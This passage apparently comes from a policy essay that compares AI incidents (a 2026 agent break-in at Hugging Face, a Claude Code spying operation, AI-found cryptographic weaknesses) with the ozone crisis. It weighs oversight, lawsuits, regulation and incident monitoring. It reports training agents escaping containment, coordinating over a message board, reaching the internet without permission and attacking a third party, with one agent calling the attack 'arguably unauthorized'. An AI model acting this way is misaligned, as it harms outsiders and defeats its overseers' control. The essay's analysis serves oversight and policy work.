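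For weeks the public also depended on OpenAI for details of the incident. On 24 July Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more information and that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had avoided journalists' questions about it.

METR's investigation only partly removed this dependence. OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could examine, which excluded earlier incidents in training and most of the later intrusion into its own network. It could remove any non-public information from the report, and for commercial reasons it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators could not question the main model because OpenAI had shut it down. The three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI systems that they describe as often unreliable, using about $400,000 in free credits from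 OpenAI.

They also admit to a conflict of interest that the ozone scientists did not have. They knew their work might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again, and this influenced some of their decisions while they edited the report and agreed on the redactions. They stand by their conclusions, and their finding about motive does differ from OpenAI's first account.

### Signs that OpenAI missed

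Warning signs appeared weeks before the Hugging Face breach. On 12 May an agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file, and on 26 May another reached the internet without permission. An internal OpenAI team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. In early July the agents' activity knocked out a shared internal service, which OpenAI's security staff rebuilt before letting the tests resume. The staff who led the response did not understand what the agents' message board meant. Agents had set up a new board by 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) draws the same conclusion from OpenAI's technical report.

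The British Antarctic Survey made a similar mistake with its unprocessed readings, but it lost several years, while OpenAI lost about six weeks. Even six weeks may matter, because OpenAI expects other companies' models, including ones anyone can download, will soon have abilities comparable to those of the July agents.

### What the July incident set in motion

The lawsuit in California is the clearest consequence. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, issued by the California Attorney General's Office (2026), shows that the state was specifically investigating the Hugging Face incident. Rob Bonta, the attorney general, announced the investigation in September, served the subpoena at the end of that month and sued on 16 November. It seems very unlikely that he would have taken any of these steps without the break-in.

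Bonta alleges in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that OpenAI knowingly tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

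The penalties may be small. The state wants $2,500 for each proven violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted 80 incidents once against both, the total would be $400,000, about as much as METR's free credits were worth. The court might instead count violations by, for example, the number of people OpenAI misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. It is also seeking court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices, which would matter more.

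*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesman objecting that the suit singles out the company for a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified. There is evidence for this. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had reported agents escaping their test environments to cheat. The objection may help OpenAI in court, but it also suggests that one state's suit against one company is too narrow a response.

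The connection with the White House Accord is weaker. On 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed voluntary commitments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies must set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to the same report, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

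The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also mentions protections against unintended system access, which is what had gone wrong in July. The break-in probably shaped that commitment. It explains the rest of the pact less well, since Trump used the same occasion to support a rapid expansion of data centres. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Concern about AI had also been growing fast since the start of the year, so a similar pledge might have come without the break-in.

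Congress has not passed anything. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in December 2026 by Transformer, a publication on AI policy, describes three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to third parties.

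Approval before release would not have stopped July's attack, because the main model was never up for release. Government evaluators inside OpenAI might have recognized the warning signs in May, and the liability rule would protect third parties like Hugging Face. The SAFE AI Act fits the incident so well that its drafters probably had it in mind, but the fit doesn't prove this, since lawyers had been proposing liability for AI developers for years. Comparing the Act with a draft from before July would show which provisions are new.

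### A spying operation that the provider exposed

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to run a spying operation against about thirty organizations and had broken into a small number of them. It believed the Chinese state was sponsoring the hackers. Human operators chose the targets and made a few key decisions, and the agent did most of the rest on its own.

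Few people outside the security world had a reason to remember the spying operation. Spies try not to disrupt anything, so there were no queues or blackouts, and most of the victims remained anonymous. But specialists could see that one group might now attack many targets with few skilled people. Anthropic itself wrote that the barriers to sophisticated attacks had "dropped substantially".

Anthropic, which had the records of what the hackers had asked its model to do, made the attribution itself. Outsiders had to trust the company about who the hackers were and how much of the work the model did. Some did not, including Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who dismissed the alarm as an attempt to win regulation that would hurt freely available models. CFC makers who admitted harm were believable because the admission plainly counted against their own product. An AI company that reports a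 dangerous use of its model also advertises how capable the model is, so sceptics can suspect a selfish motive.

The role of AI is also less certain here than in the July attack on Hugging Face. A state-sponsored group might well have managed the same break-ins with more staff and time. No person ordered the Hugging Face attack, so nobody could argue that it would have happened without AI.

The operation served as an early warning, eight months before the public heard about Hugging Face. Anthropic banned the hackers' accounts and alerted the victims. A company can respond this way only when it runs the model on its own computers, because hackers who download a model need no account.

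### Weak cryptography and a replacement that was ready

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first, and they named no algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027. Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch.

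The replacement existed because of an older forecast. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could break the most widely used forms of encryption. No such machine existed, but NIST, the American standards agency, began looking for replacements in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024. Shor's argument gave an early theoretical warning, as Molina and Rowland's had for ozone, but the new encryption was finished before the alarm, whereas CFC users in 1985 were still years away from having substitutes ready.

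Whether the warning is timely depends partly on messages that people have already sent. A spy can record encrypted traffic today and read it once a method becomes available. The cryptographer Michele Mosca put the problem as an inequality. If x is the number of years a message must stay secret, y the number of years it takes to change the encryption and z the number of years until an attacker can break it, then it is already too late when

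x + y > z

If a medical record must stay private for ten years and switching to new encryption takes six months, attackers would have to remain unaware of the weaknesses for ten and a half years. Traffic that spies have already stored is like the CFCs that were in the air by 1990, because no later decision can remove it. But old recordings matter much less if the weaknesses affect only digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, and the companies have not said whether they do.

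Outsiders can confirm little for themselves. Two companies found weaknesses separately. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, told The Record that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. This is better than one company's word, but the public must still trust people who have seen the evidence.

There are also doubts about the substitute. On 30 November Anthropic published a method, found by one of its models, that would let a quantum computer solve some of the mathematical problems related to the new standards much faster. A panel of cryptographers judged that the method does not break the standards themselves. The panel expected the attack to improve but still advised everyone to switch. HCFCs were in a similar position in 1990, when they were good enough to replace the more harmful CFCs but were still under suspicion.

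Governments and companies responded faster to the cryptographic discovery than to the other two events, even though the public understood it least. Only a few officials and engineers needed convincing, and they knew what to install. They are replacing the cryptography, but nobody is using the discovery to restrict the AI that made it. After Chernobyl, governments similarly agreed on a narrower problem, how to report accidents.

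### The four events side by side

| Event | Legibility | Attribution | Timeliness | Available response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone hole, 1985 | High once NASA had mapped it, and it came back every spring | Public scientists, in 34 months | Too late for Antarctica, in time for most of the world | Treaty talks already planned, substitutes unfinished |
| Spying operation, 2025 | Low outside the security world | The provider, with little that others could check | Early, while the damage was limited | Account bans, which cannot reach downloaded models |
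| Hugging Face, July 2026 | High as news, but people drew different lessons | The developer, ten days after the break-in, with a limited outside check | Too late for Hugging Face, unknown for larger dangers | Better containment, and no agreed policy beyond it |
| Cryptography, December 2026 | Low, because the details are secret | Two developers, with confirmation from a British agency | Apparently before any attack, but perhaps not for recorded messages | Replacement standards published in 2024 |

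### Why CFCs were easier to control

A tonne of CFC-11 does the same damage whichever factory made it, so the treaty could limit CFCs by the tonne. Nobody has found such a unit for AI. Computing power comes closest, since it is measurable and depends on chips that few companies can make. But it would be a poor guide to the July incident, because although the agents used unusually large amounts of it, the attack also depended on unsolvable tasks, a leaky test environment and staff who did not connect the warning signs.

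CFCs and advanced AI both started with few producers, but AI can spread to others faster. A country that wanted to make CFCs had to build a plant, whereas anyone with enough storage can copy a model that its developer has released for download. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months. If downloadable models matched the July agents within a year, the rules would start at least six months after the abilities they were supposed to limit to a few developers had become widely available.

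The ozone negotiators also had a numerical target, about 2 ppbv of chlorine. A comparable target for AI might be a maximum rate of serious incidents, but it would be very hard to verify. If the true rate is p per run, the chance of seeing no incident in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent sure that the rate is below p, a tester needs about 3/p runs without an incident. For a rate of one in a million, that is about three million runs. The runs would also have to be independent, but agents can act together, as 700 did when they joined the same attack in July. The next model might also behave differently, so the tester would have to repeat the tests.

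Substitutes worked for CFCs because customers wanted cold food and clean circuit boards and did not care which chemicals were used. Cryptography is similar, since people want private messages and few have heard of the algorithms. With AI agents, the dangerous qualities are much of what customers pay for. Programmers value an agent that persists with hard problems and finds flaws in software, and those same abilities made it dangerous to Hugging Face. DuPont could give up CFCs and still be a large chemical company because they were a small part of its business, but OpenAI and Anthropic have no business other than AI.

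The Montreal Protocol was also easy to strengthen, because its parties could vote to tighten the controls for everyone. The White House Accord is voluntary and covers six American companies. It might become stronger, as the weak 1987 treaty did, but no vote can bind a company that decides to leave. The bills would create an American regulator, which could tighten its own rules but not bind a developer that operates entirely in another country.

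The most fundamental difference is who holds the evidence. The ozone scientists could gather their own every spring. In the AI cases, the evidence was on the computers of the company that built the model. The company could share it generously, as OpenAI did when it invited METR back twice, but it still decided who saw what.

### Where AI has the advantage

Computers keep records of what AI agents do, so the evidence is more direct than it was for the ozone hole, where scientists had to infer what chlorine was doing from concentrations of gases. METR had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents, along with about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. In one transcript, an agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" but still saw it as a way to its goal.

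A developer can also repeat an event with one thing changed, which no atmospheric scientist could do. OpenAI could run the same model in a sealed copy of the test without the 198 unsolved tasks and see whether a message board still formed. If it did, impossible tasks would explain less than it appears from the figures. An experiment like this could settle in days the kind of dispute that, for the ozone hole, lasted until aircraft flew into it. But it would require access to the model, which OpenAI has blocked even for its own researchers.

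The records have other weaknesses besides the false entries. METR's data lacked some of the communication about the attack, and few investigators can check records on this scale without AI. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but they refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker, so it used a freely downloadable model instead.

Some of the companies are also giving outside evaluators a more permanent place inside them. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four groups, including METR, that publish their own findings within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay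 publication.

An evaluator already on site might have connected the signs in May, but the investigators did not arrive until the end of July. According to The Decoder, METR also wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to let independent researchers investigate the worst or at least review the company's own inquiry. So far companies do this voluntarily and can stop. The government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would be closer to the position of the scientists who flew over Antarctica, because they would not need the company's invitation.
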